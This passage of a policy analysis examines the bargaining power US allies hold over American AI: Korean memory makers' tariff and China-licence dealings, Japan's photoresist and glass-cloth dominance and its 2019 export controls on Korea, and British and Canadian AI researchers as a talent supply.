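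### A tariff promise tied to Taiwan's

After trade talks with Seoul, Washington said in a November 2025 joint fact sheet that it "intends" any Section 232 tariff on Korean semiconductors to be no worse than the terms of a future American agreement covering at least as much chip trade. In practice, this meant an agreement with Taiwan. Washington decides whether the trade volumes are comparable. Korea also pledged $350 billion of investment, which gave it no control over American AI.

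The clause let Seoul benefit from Taipei's bargaining, but Seoul did not know what Taipei would get. Taiwan's January 2026 terms, which give duty-free quotas to companies that build in America, suit TSMC much better than the Korean memory makers. SK Hynix is building an HBM packaging plant in Indiana, and Samsung's Texas factory makes logic chips, but neither company makes memory wafers in America, so the same formula could leave them with a small quota.

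Washington kept threatening tariffs after making the promise. The same month, Lutnick told foreign memory makers to build in America or pay a 100 percent tariff, and Trump threatened to raise the general tariff on Korean goods because the National Assembly had not approved the deal. As with Taiwan, Washington had still not imposed the broad chip tariff by late 2026, so the promise had not yet been tested.

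### Permission to run plants in China

Both Korean companies own large factories in China that need American tools and parts. Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. The American export controls of October 2022 could have cut off these supplies, but Washington first exempted the plants and in 2023 gave them an open-ended authorisation called Validated End User status.

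On 29 August 2025, four days after President Lee Jae-myung met Trump in Washington, the Commerce Department announced that it would end the authorisations, which it called a "Biden-era loophole". Annual licences with quantity limits replaced them at the end of the year. The licences cover certain equipment but exclude anything that would upgrade a plant's technology or expand its capacity, according to Nam (2026) in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*.

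An annual licence gives Washington convenient counter-leverage, because it can let the permit expire instead of announcing a new sanction. The Korean companies make their HBM in South Korea, so an expiry would hurt them without interrupting supply of the memory that American AI needs most.

### New York and Dalian

In 2026 SK Hynix tried to exchange American investment for looser limits in China. Its California subsidiary, Solidigm, which makes storage drives, planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, and possibly $100 billion over time. It made the project conditional on permission to install American equipment in empty clean-room space at Dalian, where the extra production would help pay for the New York plants.

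Lee's Asia Times essay, *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (2026), uses the dispute to argue that Washington is burdening the companies whose investment it wants. The Reuters report that Lee cites, republished by AsiaOne as *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), describes the talks in more detail. Solidigm's executives met Lutnick and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler in late August, and the officials seemed excited about the factory. The company met Commerce officials nearly ten times in all and redrafted its applications with their help.

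At a meeting in late October, Kessler nonetheless refused to let more American tools into China for upgrades or expansion, though the department never formally denied the licence. SK Hynix also needed the Treasury to waive limits on outbound investment, and the Treasury waited for Commerce to decide. SK Hynix was still negotiating a separate licence to maintain the Dalian plant through 2027, which gave it a reason not to push too hard.

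Solidigm abandoned the New York plan in early December and ended its option on the land. The extra licences had still not come, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026), although a source also blamed the weaker NAND market. Anthony Picente, the county executive, said Solidigm could not get what it needed to commit "to this site, or to any site, at this time" (China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026)). He also mentioned a federal tax credit due to expire at the end of the year.

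Lee is right that the two American policies collided, and Washington evidently cared more about limiting China than about winning this factory. But the case is weak evidence about HBM. SK Hynix was offering a future NAND plant, in a market with several other suppliers and falling prices. None of these reports mentions a threat to slow deliveries to Nvidia or a role for the Korean government in the licence talks. Korean authorities appear only as critics of a plan to list Solidigm in the United States, which they feared would harm SK Hynix's shareholders.

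### Who gains from scarcity

A shortage gives the seller of a partly replaceable input more leverage because the replacement is sold out too. It also gives the seller other customers. SK Hynix could fill idle HBM capacity with ordinary DRAM in 2026 and sell it at high prices. DRAM averaged $1.90 a gigabit in the third quarter. A wafer yields about three times as many gigabits of ordinary DRAM as of HBM, so the same wafer area would earn the equivalent of $5.70 per gigabit of HBM, slightly more than the top of TrendForce's price range for HBM4 in 2027.

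Suppose the total value in the earlier bargaining formula is 100 and that, in a normal market, the American outside option is worth 70 and the Korean one 10. The Korean side then gets 20. If scarcity lowers the American option to 40 and raises the Korean one to 30, the Korean side gets 45. These numbers are invented, but the American option did worsen and the Korean one did improve in 2026.

South Korea's advantage will probably last only until new factories open around 2028. High prices are already financing a substitute supply from Micron that would weaken Korea's position. By September, American customers had signed 26 long-term agreements with Micron, some running to 2031, with about $150 billion in remaining orders. They backed these agreements with $32 billion of financial commitments, mostly cash deposits.

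For now, Samsung and SK Hynix hold most of the bargaining power, rather than the government in Seoul. They use it to get higher prices, deposits and purchase guarantees, and have no obvious reason to give up any of these so that Korean hospitals can use an American model. They also compete fiercely, so if one held back its HBM, the other would take its customers. An agreement to do so together would be legally risky. In 2005 Samsung and Hynix, as SK Hynix was then called, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices and paid fines of $300 million and $185 million.

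Only the government could coordinate a refusal lawfully. It can require permits for strategic exports, and Korean law requires companies to seek approval for, or at least report, transfers of advanced memory technology abroad. A halt limited to HBM would cost fairly little at first, because HBM makes up only about an eighth of the two companies' DRAM revenue by Bernstein's estimates. But Korea relies on American troops to deter North Korea, its carmakers rely on American buyers, and its chip factories need American tools and Japanese materials, which Tokyo restricted in 2019. Most Korean HBM goes to packaging plants in Taiwan and elsewhere in Asia, so a halt would affect other countries before American data centres.

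Seoul would have a better chance if it acted when its companies signed long-term contracts. It could offer them tax relief or financing for new factories if they made part of the supply conditional on Korean access to American models and computing power. Buyers would find such a clause easier to accept than a sudden halt in supply, and the Korean companies would have a reason to ask for it. But according to 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, the large North American cloud companies had already finished negotiating multi-year supply agreements by the third quarter of 2026, and price caps in such agreements covered about half of all DRAM purchases.

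## Japanese materials and precision equipment

Samsung, SK Hynix, TSMC and Intel all print their most advanced chips with Japanese chemicals and use Japanese machines to spread those chemicals on the wafer. The Japanese suppliers are less well known than ASML or TSMC, and many of their products have small markets. In July 2019 Japan restricted exports of three materials to South Korea's chip and display factories. Economists have since studied the trade data in detail, and this is the best-documented case of an allied government restricting such inputs.

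### Seven inputs

Japanese firms lead in all seven inputs below, though by very different margins.

| Input | Function | Leading Japanese firms | Japanese share | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV photoresist | Light-sensitive coating that takes the chip's pattern | TOK, JSR, Shin-Etsu | 90–95% | Dongjin (South Korea), Lam Research (US) |
| EUV mask blanks | Mirror-coated plates from which companies make masks | Hoya, AGC | Over 90% | S&S Tech (South Korea), at an early stage |
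| EUV mask inspection | Looks for mask defects with the same light that will print the chip | Lasertec | Close to 100% | KLA (US), with other light or electron beams |
| Coating and developing machines | Spread the resist, then wash part of it away after exposure | Tokyo Electron | 100% on EUV lines | Semes (South Korea), mainly for older processes |
| Silicon wafers | Discs on which factories build chips | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO | About half | GlobalWafers (Taiwan), Siltronic (Germany), SK Siltron (South Korea) |
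| Insulating film | Separates the layers of wiring in a package's base | Ajinomoto | Over 95% | Small Taiwanese makers |
| Low-expansion glass cloth | Keeps the package's base flat as the chip heats up | Nittobo | About 90% | Taiwan Glass, not yet at the same quality |

The range for resist comes from two estimates. TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025) puts Japan's share at 95 percent for EUV resist and over 70 percent for all photoresist, while Digital Today, a Korean news site, puts the three leading firms' share of EUV resist at about 90 percent. The coating-machine figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis and is a few years old. The shares for mask inspection, wafers and insulating film are common industry estimates.

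Japan's position is weakest in wafers, because companies in three other places already make them at scale and GlobalWafers has a plant in Texas. The most serious American challenge is in resist, where Lam Research deposits a dry resist from vapour that could replace both the Japanese liquid and the Japanese machine that spreads it. The Oregon start-up Inpria also challenged Japanese resist with one made from tin oxide, but JSR bought it in 2021.

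### Why small markets are slow to replace

The American company Kodak developed photoresist in the 1950s, and Japan's TOK began work on its own version only in 1962, according to Mizuho Bank. Japanese makers have since built up secret recipes, which rivals can't easily work out from a sample because small changes in the polymers alter how the resist behaves.

A rival with a good resist formula would still need a chipmaker to approve it. *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* (Goodman, Kim and VerWey, 2019) describes how the chipmaker sends its requirements to a resist company, tests several samples and asks for changes, which takes weeks or months. The supplier then needs several more months to show that it can mass-produce the chosen resist at consistent quality. Tom's Hardware reports that each new chip generation takes hundreds of test cycles between the supplier and the foundry.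 Even an existing supplier must requalify after changing an ingredient, which TrendForce says takes about a year at Samsung and SK Hynix, and longer for their newest processes.

Chipmakers are this careful because contamination is expensive. In early 2019 TSMC received a bad batch of resist, scrapped tens of thousands of wafers and lost about $550 million in revenue for the quarter. Factories also etch and clean wafers with an acid, hydrogen fluoride. China makes most of the world's supply, but traces of arsenic or phosphorus in the crude acid can ruin a chip, so Japanese companies import it and sell a purified version.

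The small market also discourages newcomers. South Korea, one of the two largest buyers of photoresist, imported about $26 million of it a month from Japan in 2018–19. A newcomer that took a tenth of those sales would have brought in about $31 million a year, a small return on years of research. DuPont of the United States and Merck of Germany had both stopped developing EUV resist by 2019, and Goodman and colleagues thought the two companies would need several years to restart.

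### When a stoppage would hurt

A lithography machine would probably decline gradually without service, but a factory uses up resist every day. If resist stopped arriving, the factory would run normally until its stock ran out, after which it could not print the layers that needed it.

Factories can't hold very large stocks. Goodman and colleagues report that resist has a shelf life of three to six months. A factory that needed a year to requalify a replacement would therefore go nine months without a usable product if it had three months of stock, and six months if it had a full supply of the longest-lasting resist. Wccftech's *Japan Stalls Vital Chemical Exports To South Korean Chipmakers* adds that hydrogen fluoride is toxic and needs special storage, so a factory may have no room for extra supplies.

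Wafers and glass cloth keep longer, so a cautious buyer could store more of them. Mask blanks fall in between. A finished mask can print many wafers, so a halt in shipments of blanks would first delay new chip designs while current ones stayed in production. A halt in shipments of Tokyo Electron's or Lasertec's machines would work much like a halt in ASML's.

### The glass-cloth shortage

The base under an AI processor has a core of resin and woven glass. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million for each degree Celsius of warming, and ordinary glass fibre expands by roughly twice as much. In a large package, that difference can bend the base and crack the joints. Nittobo, a textile company, makes a glass cloth called T-glass that expands by 2.8 parts per million per degree. As packages get bigger, manufacturers are doubling the amount of T-glass in the core, according to TrendForce.

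The supply of T-glass has not kept up with demand. Wang and Wang's *T-Glass shortage chokes CoWoS substrate supply, Nittobo delays ramp-up* dates the shortage from the end of 2024. Counterpoint Research expected a 20 percent shortfall in the finished bases and no new factories before 2027. TrendForce's *Glass Fiber Cloth* (2026) expected no relief before mid-2026, and analysts cited in Sherry Chen (2026) expected the shortage to last until at least late 2027.

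Nittobo, the market leader, will have needed about three years to catch up with demand for a product it already makes, even with eager customers and high prices. Tom's Hardware reports that the company is tripling capacity at its Fukushima plant. A newcomer would also have to develop the process, and four to five years seems a reasonable guess for replacing most of Nittobo's output. Quartz cloth might perform better, but it costs more and is so hard that circuit-board makers would have to change their drilling equipment.

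Apple reportedly sent staff to Japan to secure more cloth, and they met suppliers and government officials (Tom's Hardware). The government could therefore have asked for something in return, but there is no report that it did.

### Three chemicals for South Korea

In late 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan objected that a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims. On 1 July 2019 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced tighter controls on exports to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, a tough plastic used mainly in flexible displays. METI said South Korea had handled sensitive goods improperly. Most outside observers saw the controls as retaliation for the court ruling.

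The measure tightened licensing without banning exports. Exporters had been able to ship under bulk licences that covered many sales, but from 4 July they needed individual ones, with details of the product and its final user. Korean accounts often describe a licence for every shipment. CISTEC, a Japanese export-control association, replies in its opinion on South Korea's draft of a revised notice that the requirement applied to each contract, and only to grades on international control lists. In August Japan also removed South Korea from its list of preferred trading partners.

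The dispute could have hurt South Korea far more than Japan. Goodman and colleagues calculated that South Korea bought $33.6 million a month of the listed chemicals from Japan and exported $8.4 billion a month of chips and display parts that depended on them. For every dollar of sales Japan put at risk, Korea stood to lose about $250. A market analyst quoted by ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank, thought the dispute might cut South Korean GDP by as much as 2.6 percent.

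### What happened to each material

*Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* (Kim 2024) uses Korean customs records to follow the imports. The changes below are in import value, relative to the average for the 18 months before the announcement.

| Imports from Japan | July 2019 | Average, July 2019 to December 2020 | Japan's share of Korean imports, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
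| Photoresist | +92% | +10% | 94% → 94% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | +9% | −17% | 45% → 40% |
| Hydrogen fluoride | −83% | −88% | 43% → 11% |

Of the restricted chemicals, hydrogen fluoride had by far the largest fall in exports. In *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, Makioka and Zhang (2024) compared Japan's exports of each restricted chemical to South Korea with its exports of similar chemicals and its exports to other countries. They estimate that the controls cut hydrogen fluoride exports by 96.8 percent in the third quarter of 2019. An earlier version, Makioka and Zhang (2023), put the fall at 87.9 percent, so the figure depends on the method, but a collapse is also plain in the raw data.

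Because Japan never enforced a ban, Kim attributes the fall to Korean companies switching suppliers. That is probably right for 2020, but less convincing for the first weeks. METI issued its first individual licence for any of the three chemicals only on 8 August, and exporters waiting for paperwork would also explain why imports from Japan dropped to almost nothing that month.

South Korea found substitutes quickly. Imports from Taiwan and the United States rose, and in January 2020 the Korean government announced that a local company, Soulbrain, could mass-produce acid pure enough for chips. Samsung was using Korean acid in part of its production by September. Korean imports from China fell by about 35 percent in Kim's data, which suggests that domestic purification replaced much of the Japanese product.

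With **photoresist**, by contrast, Korean companies bought almost an extra month's supply from Japan in July, cut their purchases while they used it up, and returned to normal within a year. Makioka and Zhang estimate that the value of resist imports from Belgium also rose more than tenfold, mostly because the price per kilogram went up, which suggests Samsung was now buying EUV resist there. The Belgian supplier was a joint venture between JSR and the research institute IMEC, so Samsung avoided the Japanese government's licensing but still relied on a Japanese company. Samsung reportedly bought six to ten months' worth, which must have arrived in stages if the shelf-life estimates are right.

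The totals are a poor measure of the resist that Japan restricted. EUV and other controlled grades made up less than 1 percent of the customs category by weight, although EUV resist cost $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram, compared with about $150 for the average Japanese resist. In December 2019 METI let some resist exporters return to three-year bulk licences.

**Fluorinated polyimide** is hard to assess because no customs code isolates it. Estimates of Japan's share before the dispute range from 21 to 94 percent, depending on the code used. Makioka and Zhang found no clear effect, and Kim found a modest shift from Japan to China.

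Kim built a model to explain why one announcement had such different results. The risk that Japan would refuse a licence gave Korean buyers a reason to stockpile, and the extra paperwork gave them a reason to buy elsewhere. Buyers stockpiled when Japan supplied nearly all of a chemical and switched suppliers when it supplied less than half. This held even when Kim assumed that all three chemicals were equally easy to substitute, so Japan's initial share explains most of the difference. The model also implies that in early August 2019 Korean companies saw a 45 percent chance of losing access in the next two weeks. Kim inferred that number from trade data and the volume of news coverage, not from a survey of the companies, so it is only a rough guide to what they believed.

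### The effect on production

Korean chip factories seem to have kept running. Makioka and Zhang found a drop in the quantity of chips South Korea exported in late 2019, but the world memory market was already weak, and they call the evidence inconclusive. They also estimate falls of more than 97 percent in Korean imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands and Germany in the third quarter of 2019, and suggest that companies put off buying machines they might lack the chemicals to use. Memory makers were cutting investment that year anyway, so the controls may explain only part of the drop in equipment imports.

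The longer-term effects on chemical companies were worse for Japan. The South Korean government chose 100 strategic products, including the three restricted ones, and promised 7.8 trillion won (about $6.5 billion) over seven years to make them at home. Average sales at four large Korean chemical companies were 39 percent higher in 2019–2021 than in the three years before. One of the four, ENF Technology, had previously imported its hydrogen fluoride from Morita Chemical of Japan.

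Morita and three other Japanese suppliers expanded production inside South Korea, where their subsidiaries' sales rose 56 percent. Sales at the parent companies in Japan fell by about 15 percent between 2018 and 2021. These figures cover only four firms and a period that partly overlaps with the pandemic. According to the 2023 version of the study, Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to the United States also rose by 95 percent, which helped make up for the lost Korean business.

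### What Tokyo gained

For more than three years Tokyo gained very little. South Korea did not overturn the court ruling. It removed Japan from its own list of preferred partners, complained to the World Trade Organization and announced that it would end an agreement to share military intelligence. It backed away from that last step in November 2019 under heavy American pressure.

The breakthrough came after South Korea elected a new president, Yoon Suk Yeol, who wanted better relations with Japan. On 6 March 2023 his government announced that a Korean foundation would compensate the victims with donations from Korean companies, so the Japanese companies would not have to pay. The same day the two governments agreed to discuss the export controls. Ten days later METI decided to restore bulk licences for the three chemicals, and Seoul agreed to withdraw its WTO complaint. *Japan to lift restrictions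 on export of 3 chip components to Korea* (2023), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, described this as the end of 44 months of restrictions.

Tokyo never admitted making a trade. METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023) attributes the change in Japan's controls to improvements in South Korea's own export controls. In METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), the minister insisted that Japan had "revised" its controls, not lifted them. South Korea returned to the preferred list on 21 July, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2023).

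Japan eventually got a compensation arrangement it could accept. The restrictions may have helped by giving Tokyo something to offer in return, but Yoon had his own reasons to settle, including the threat from North Korea. His predecessor, Moon Jae-in, faced the same restrictions for almost three years and used them to rally support for Korean industry.

### Could Japan do this to the United States?

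Tokyo at least has the legal tools to restrict exports. METI can move a product from bulk to individual licences without a new law, and it has done so against a friendly country. The government also has an unusual link to JSR, one of the main resist makers, which the state-backed fund Japan Investment Corporation bought in 2024. Lapedus, in *The Latest News In Lithography*, cites a Reuters report that the fund is considering selling JSR, possibly to Fujifilm or Mitsubishi Chemical.

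The 2019 dispute is poor evidence of how Washington would react to a halt in supply. Japan kept granting licences, and no Korean chipmaker had to choose between closing factories and asking its government to concede. A full stoppage of EUV resist would be far more painful, and the Korean data don't rule out a quick American concession. But South Korea had only limited ways to hurt Japan in return, whereas the United States keeps about 50,000 troops in Japan, has promised to defend it against China and North Korea, and buys roughly a fifth of its exports, including many cars. The United States could also restrict the processors and AI models that Japanese companies use. Japan would very likely give in before American factories had used up a six-month supply of resist.

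Japan would also have trouble targeting the United States directly. Like the Dutch, it could slow American AI only by restricting sales to TSMC's factories in Taiwan, because the plants in Arizona still make too few chips for restrictions on them to have much effect.

A milder measure would suit Japan better. Japan could agree in advance that materials bound for American chip factories would move to individual export licences if Washington cut Japanese users off from American models. The Korean case suggests that buyers would take this seriously from the first day, even if METI approved every application. It also suggests that Japan should leave out anything its customers can replace. Japan supplied less than half of Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports and lost most of that share, but it supplied 94 percent of Korea's photoresist imports and kept that share. On that evidence, the measure should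 cover EUV resist, mask blanks, insulating film and glass cloth, but not silicon wafers.

Japan's dealings with Washington over chip materials have so far mostly concerned China. Japan belongs to Pax Silica, and the MATCH Act's deadline would apply to both Japan and the Netherlands. In late 2025 TrendForce reported an unconfirmed rumour that Japan had tightened photoresist exports to China.

Resist makers are moving production closer to their customers, which weakens METI's control over them. JSR is building its first resist plant in Taiwan, and TrendForce reports that JSR's South Korean plant for metal oxide resist, a newer type for EUV, should open by the end of 2026. Resist from these plants would not need a Japanese export licence to reach a local chip factory, just as Samsung's supplies from Belgium did not. Some ingredients may still come from Japan, where Adeka plans to start making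 metal compounds for metal oxide resist in Ibaraki in 2028 or later.

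## British and Canadian researchers

Britain and Canada mostly supply American AI companies with researchers and sell them little hardware. Neither government can stop researchers from leaving as it could block the export of a machine. Unlike an ASML machine, which stays in Veldhoven until the company ships it, a scientist in London can take a job in San Francisco once they have a visa, and they take everything they learned in Britain with them.

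### How many researchers they supply

The leading laboratories don't publish where their researchers come from, so outsiders have to work from samples. Fry and Glennon (2025), in *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent*, followed 1,757 people who earned AI doctorates at twenty top American universities between 2014 and 2018. Judging by where they earned their first degrees, 20 percent came from China, 8 percent from India and 11 percent from all high-income countries combined. That 11 percent includes Britain and Canada, along with Germany, South Korea, Israel and many others.

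Other samples look similar. Among leading conference authors who worked at American institutions in 2019, 11 percent had first degrees from Europe and 27 percent from China (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*). The first 11 researchers Meta named for its superintelligence laboratory in 2025 were all immigrants, and seven came from China (Metz and Tan, 2025, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*).

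Such counts miss some of the allied contribution. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, lists OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever under the Soviet Union, where he was born, but he earned his doctorate in Toronto. Samples of American institutions also leave out people who work for American companies in London.

The table shows where AI researchers work. The first column is Stanford HAI's count of authors and inventors. The second comes from The Economist's analysis of NeurIPS, the largest AI conference. The third is Stanford HAI's monthly average of arrivals minus departures, multiplied by twelve.

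| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Top researchers, NeurIPS 2025 | Net migration over a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 220,520 | 1,810 | +312 |
| Britain | 34,370 | 230 | +62 |
| Canada | 31,450 | 140 | −85 |

Together, Britain and Canada have 20 to 30 percent as many researchers as the United States. British and Canadian researchers probably make up a much smaller share of the staff at American laboratories, and 5 percent seems a reasonable guess if DeepMind's British offices are excluded. DeepMind's research and engineering staff has grown 27 percent a year since 2022, and a company growing at that rate adds 5 percent to its staff in about ten weeks.

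Losing twenty particular researchers could hurt a laboratory more than losing two hundred typical ones. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes the network of people in frontier AI as small and dense, and traces several of the industry's main shifts partly to individuals who changed employers.

### DeepMind in London

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and had about 6,000 employees worldwide in 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Google DeepMind*. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) states that Britain hosts no frontier laboratory. This is wrong about where the scientists are but fair about who controls their work, because Google owns the company and the computers it needs. Britain's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. If the government somehow took over the London offices, it would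 have the researchers but far too little computing power for them.

DeepMind's London base has also become less dominant. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites data from the company Zeki showing that DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. The same data show that 60 percent of the people who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. In August 2026 its British co-founder, Demis Hassabis, gave up day-to-day control of the lab.

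Some researchers who leave for American companies may stay in Britain. Anthropic is preparing space for 800 people in London, according to FutureSearch, and OpenAI plans to make the city its largest research hub outside the United States, starting from about 30 researchers (City AM). These offices keep salaries and skills in the country, but the American companies own the results.

### Toronto, Montreal and Edmonton

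Canada's three AI centres formed around Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Richard Sutton in Edmonton. Hinton and Bengio did much to develop deep learning, the method behind today's models, and Sutton did the same for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. In 2017 the federal government put C$125 million into a national strategy that supported an institute in each city.

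These centres published most of their discoveries openly, so American companies could use them for free. Companies also hired the researchers or bought their start-ups. Google acquired Hinton's start-up in 2013 for $44 million. DeepMind opened its first laboratory outside Britain in Edmonton in 2017 and closed it in 2023, which suggests that such an office ties a company only loosely to its host country.

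Canada has its own model developer, Cohere in Toronto. BestHub's *Why the US AI Talent Edge Is Crumbling*, a summary of a consultancy report, puts average pay at Cohere at $158,000, against $267,000 for AI workers in the United States. The comparison is rough because it sets one company against a national average, but the gap is consistent with Canada's net loss of researchers.

### Could an ally ban its citizens from American projects?

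Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) lists several threats allies could use to win a share in an American AGI project, including a ban on their citizens working on AI projects based in the United States.

Canada would have trouble making such a ban lawful. Its Charter of Rights and Freedoms gives every citizen the right to leave the country, and the government would have to convince the courts that the ban was a reasonable limit on that right. Parliament can override some Charter rights by declaration, but not this one. Britain has no such constitutional guarantee, and ministers can already refuse passports on public-interest grounds. But Britain has ratified a UN covenant that protects the right to leave any country, with exceptions for reasons such as national security.

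The one close precedent is from October 2022, when the United States barred its citizens and permanent residents from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence. Many American engineers stopped work within days. So a democracy can forbid its people to join a particular foreign project without closing its borders. But that rule was aimed at a rival, and the engineers mostly wanted to keep their lives in America. Under a similar British ban, a British researcher in California could stay there, and Washington would be very unlikely to extradite someone for working at an American company.

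A ban would also cost researchers a great deal of money. Britain could try to match the companies' pay. Giving 500 researchers an extra $1 million a year each would cost $500 million a year, which is affordable for a government that has committed £2 billion to public computing by 2030. But the companies could raise their offers again, and they would still have far better computers.

Forethought concedes that such threats look unlikely today, but argues that they would become more plausible if governments believed AGI was close, and that they might not need to be very credible if the allies asked for little. This argument is stronger for lithography machines than for researchers, because American companies would presumably move researchers out of London and Toronto before a ban took effect. Korean companies similarly rushed to stockpile photoresist when Japan announced its export controls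 in 2019.

Researchers can refuse of their own accord, and Forethought expects some to grow nervous about helping to build AGI if that would leave the United States wholly dominant. Hinton left the United States for Canada in 1987, partly because he disliked military funding of AI research. FutureSearch reports that roughly 300 DeepMind employees in London have backed a union drive over military contracts. A company has to take such people seriously, but a government can't promise Washington that it will start or stop their protests.

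### What governments can control

A government has more power over a laboratory than over the people who work there. Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or unwind takeovers on security grounds, and buyers of many AI companies must notify the government in advance. The Act doesn't cover the sale of DeepMind because it excludes deals completed before November 2020. It could apply to an American bid for Ineffable Intelligence, the London start-up that David Silver founded after nearly 13 years at DeepMind. Investors have valued the start-up at $5.1 billion.

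Screening is useful because the government acts before the buyer has what it wants. Ministers could approve a takeover on condition that the research team and a copy of its models stayed in Britain. They would have to justify the condition on security grounds, and founders who expected it might move abroad before selling.

Britain could also apply export controls to DeepMind, for example by requiring a licence before the company sends new research code to California. Google would keep everything it already had, but daily work between the London and California offices would slow down. Google could then move projects to Mountain View, where FutureSearch already expects growth to concentrate, and offer the British staff transfers. Rebuilding the London teams elsewhere might take one or two years. Britain would have some bargaining power during that time, but would lose the laboratory once the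 move was complete.

Britain's existing relationship with DeepMind is friendlier. In December 2025 DeepMind agreed a partnership with the British government that included an automated materials laboratory in Britain and work on nuclear fusion (Fortune, 2025). These favours are useful, but they are closer to a purchase than to an enforceable share.

**Security clearances** would matter more if American AI development became a government project. The United States normally gives clearances only to its own citizens, so foreign scientists would probably join under an agreement between governments, as British scientists did in the atomic bomb project. The British government could then vouch for its scientists and withdraw them. Most private AI jobs require no clearance, so Britain can't use clearances as leverage now.

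Visas are better at attracting researchers than at keeping them. In July 2023 Canada offered work permits to 10,000 holders of the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, and the places ran out within two days. Employers have stronger means of keeping people. DeepMind reportedly enforces clauses that stop some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months (Fortune, 2025). California, the likely next home for these researchers, makes such clauses void, so Britain is slightly better placed to keep them. But Google controls the clauses, and they only delay a researcher's move.

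### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government employs AI experts directly at the UK AI Security Institute, which it founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and looks for ways around the models' safeguards. American companies have given it access to some models before release, under voluntary agreements.

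The institute does well on two of the five questions. Ministers can direct its work, and every new model needs new tests, so its contribution is ongoing. It does badly on replacement, because the US Commerce Department has its own testing centre and private evaluators such as METR in California do similar work. An American company could also release a model without any British test. If Britain stopped testing, the main loss would be its own early view of what the models can do.

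That early view could also help Britain enforce a promise of access. If Washington promised British users the same models as American ones, London could hardly enforce the promise without knowing which models existed and how capable they were. The institute is the part of government best placed to find out, but it can't secure the access itself. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, Britain acting alone can buy evaluation but not continued access to American frontier models.

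### How Washington drives researchers away

The United States can reduce this supply of researchers even if its allies do nothing. Its net gain of AI authors and inventors fell from a peak of about 325 a month in 2022 to 26 a month in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Visa rules are probably only part of the reason, since other countries now offer better jobs in AI than they used to.

Foreign students usually enter the United States on student visas, find internships through their professors and then join American companies. Fry and Glennon show how easily policy could disrupt this route, since limits on student numbers, on hiring foreign professors or on joint work with industry would each block a different step. In September 2025 the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which TIME warned could hurt innovation. Canadians can often avoid the H-1B because the North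 American trade agreement gives many professionals a separate work permit, but British researchers have no equivalent.

The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models went further. It barred access for foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). On its face, the directive could cut a British researcher off from a model he or she had helped to build. The suspension was temporary, and there is little sign so far that it caused many departures. But a lasting order of this kind would keep British citizens out of American frontier research far more effectively than a British law would.

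Allies would gain from this only if they could employ the people who left. An older study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that most foreign AI graduates who leave the United States go to its allies and partners, including Britain and Canada. Alán Aspuru-Guzik, a chemist who uses AI and robots to discover materials, left Harvard for Toronto in 2018 over concerns about the United States. He now leads a consortium with Canada's largest single scientific grant, according to *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025). A researcher who trains frontier models would be harder to employ, because no public grant in Britain or Canada is large enough to buy the chips needed.

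### Whether AI makes researchers easier to replace

Researchers at American laboratories already hand part of their work to coding agents, AI systems that write and test software. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported that OpenAI researchers' spending on these agents was doubling roughly every month.

If a researcher used $1,000 of AI a day (an invented figure), the cost over 230 working days would be $230,000, a little less than the average American AI salary of $267,000 in BestHub's summary. If daily spending doubled, the total would be well above that salary.

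Higher spending doesn't show how much faster research goes. If AI did half of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go at most twice as fast. It would speed up less if researchers spent much of their time waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips.

Even partial automation would weaken a threat to withdraw researchers. If agents took over 30 percent of the work of 100 researchers, the laboratory could lose 30 of them and still do as much as before, provided the agents could cover what those 30 did. The few researchers who decide which experiments to run might become more valuable for a while, since each would direct many agents, but American companies would also pay the most to relocate them.

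If AI could one day do a researcher's whole job, laboratories would expand their research by buying chips instead of hiring scientists. Britain and Canada would then lose most of the bargaining power they get from talent, and the suppliers of chips, memory and lithography machines would gain some.

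## Canadian and Nordic energy

AI laboratories need electricity to run their chips, and American grids are struggling to connect new data centres. Canada can export electricity and uranium to the United States, and Canada, Norway, Sweden, Finland and Iceland can host data centres. American buyers can replace imported power with gas turbines, other plants or other sites, but a data centre abroad puts the computers themselves under the host country's law.

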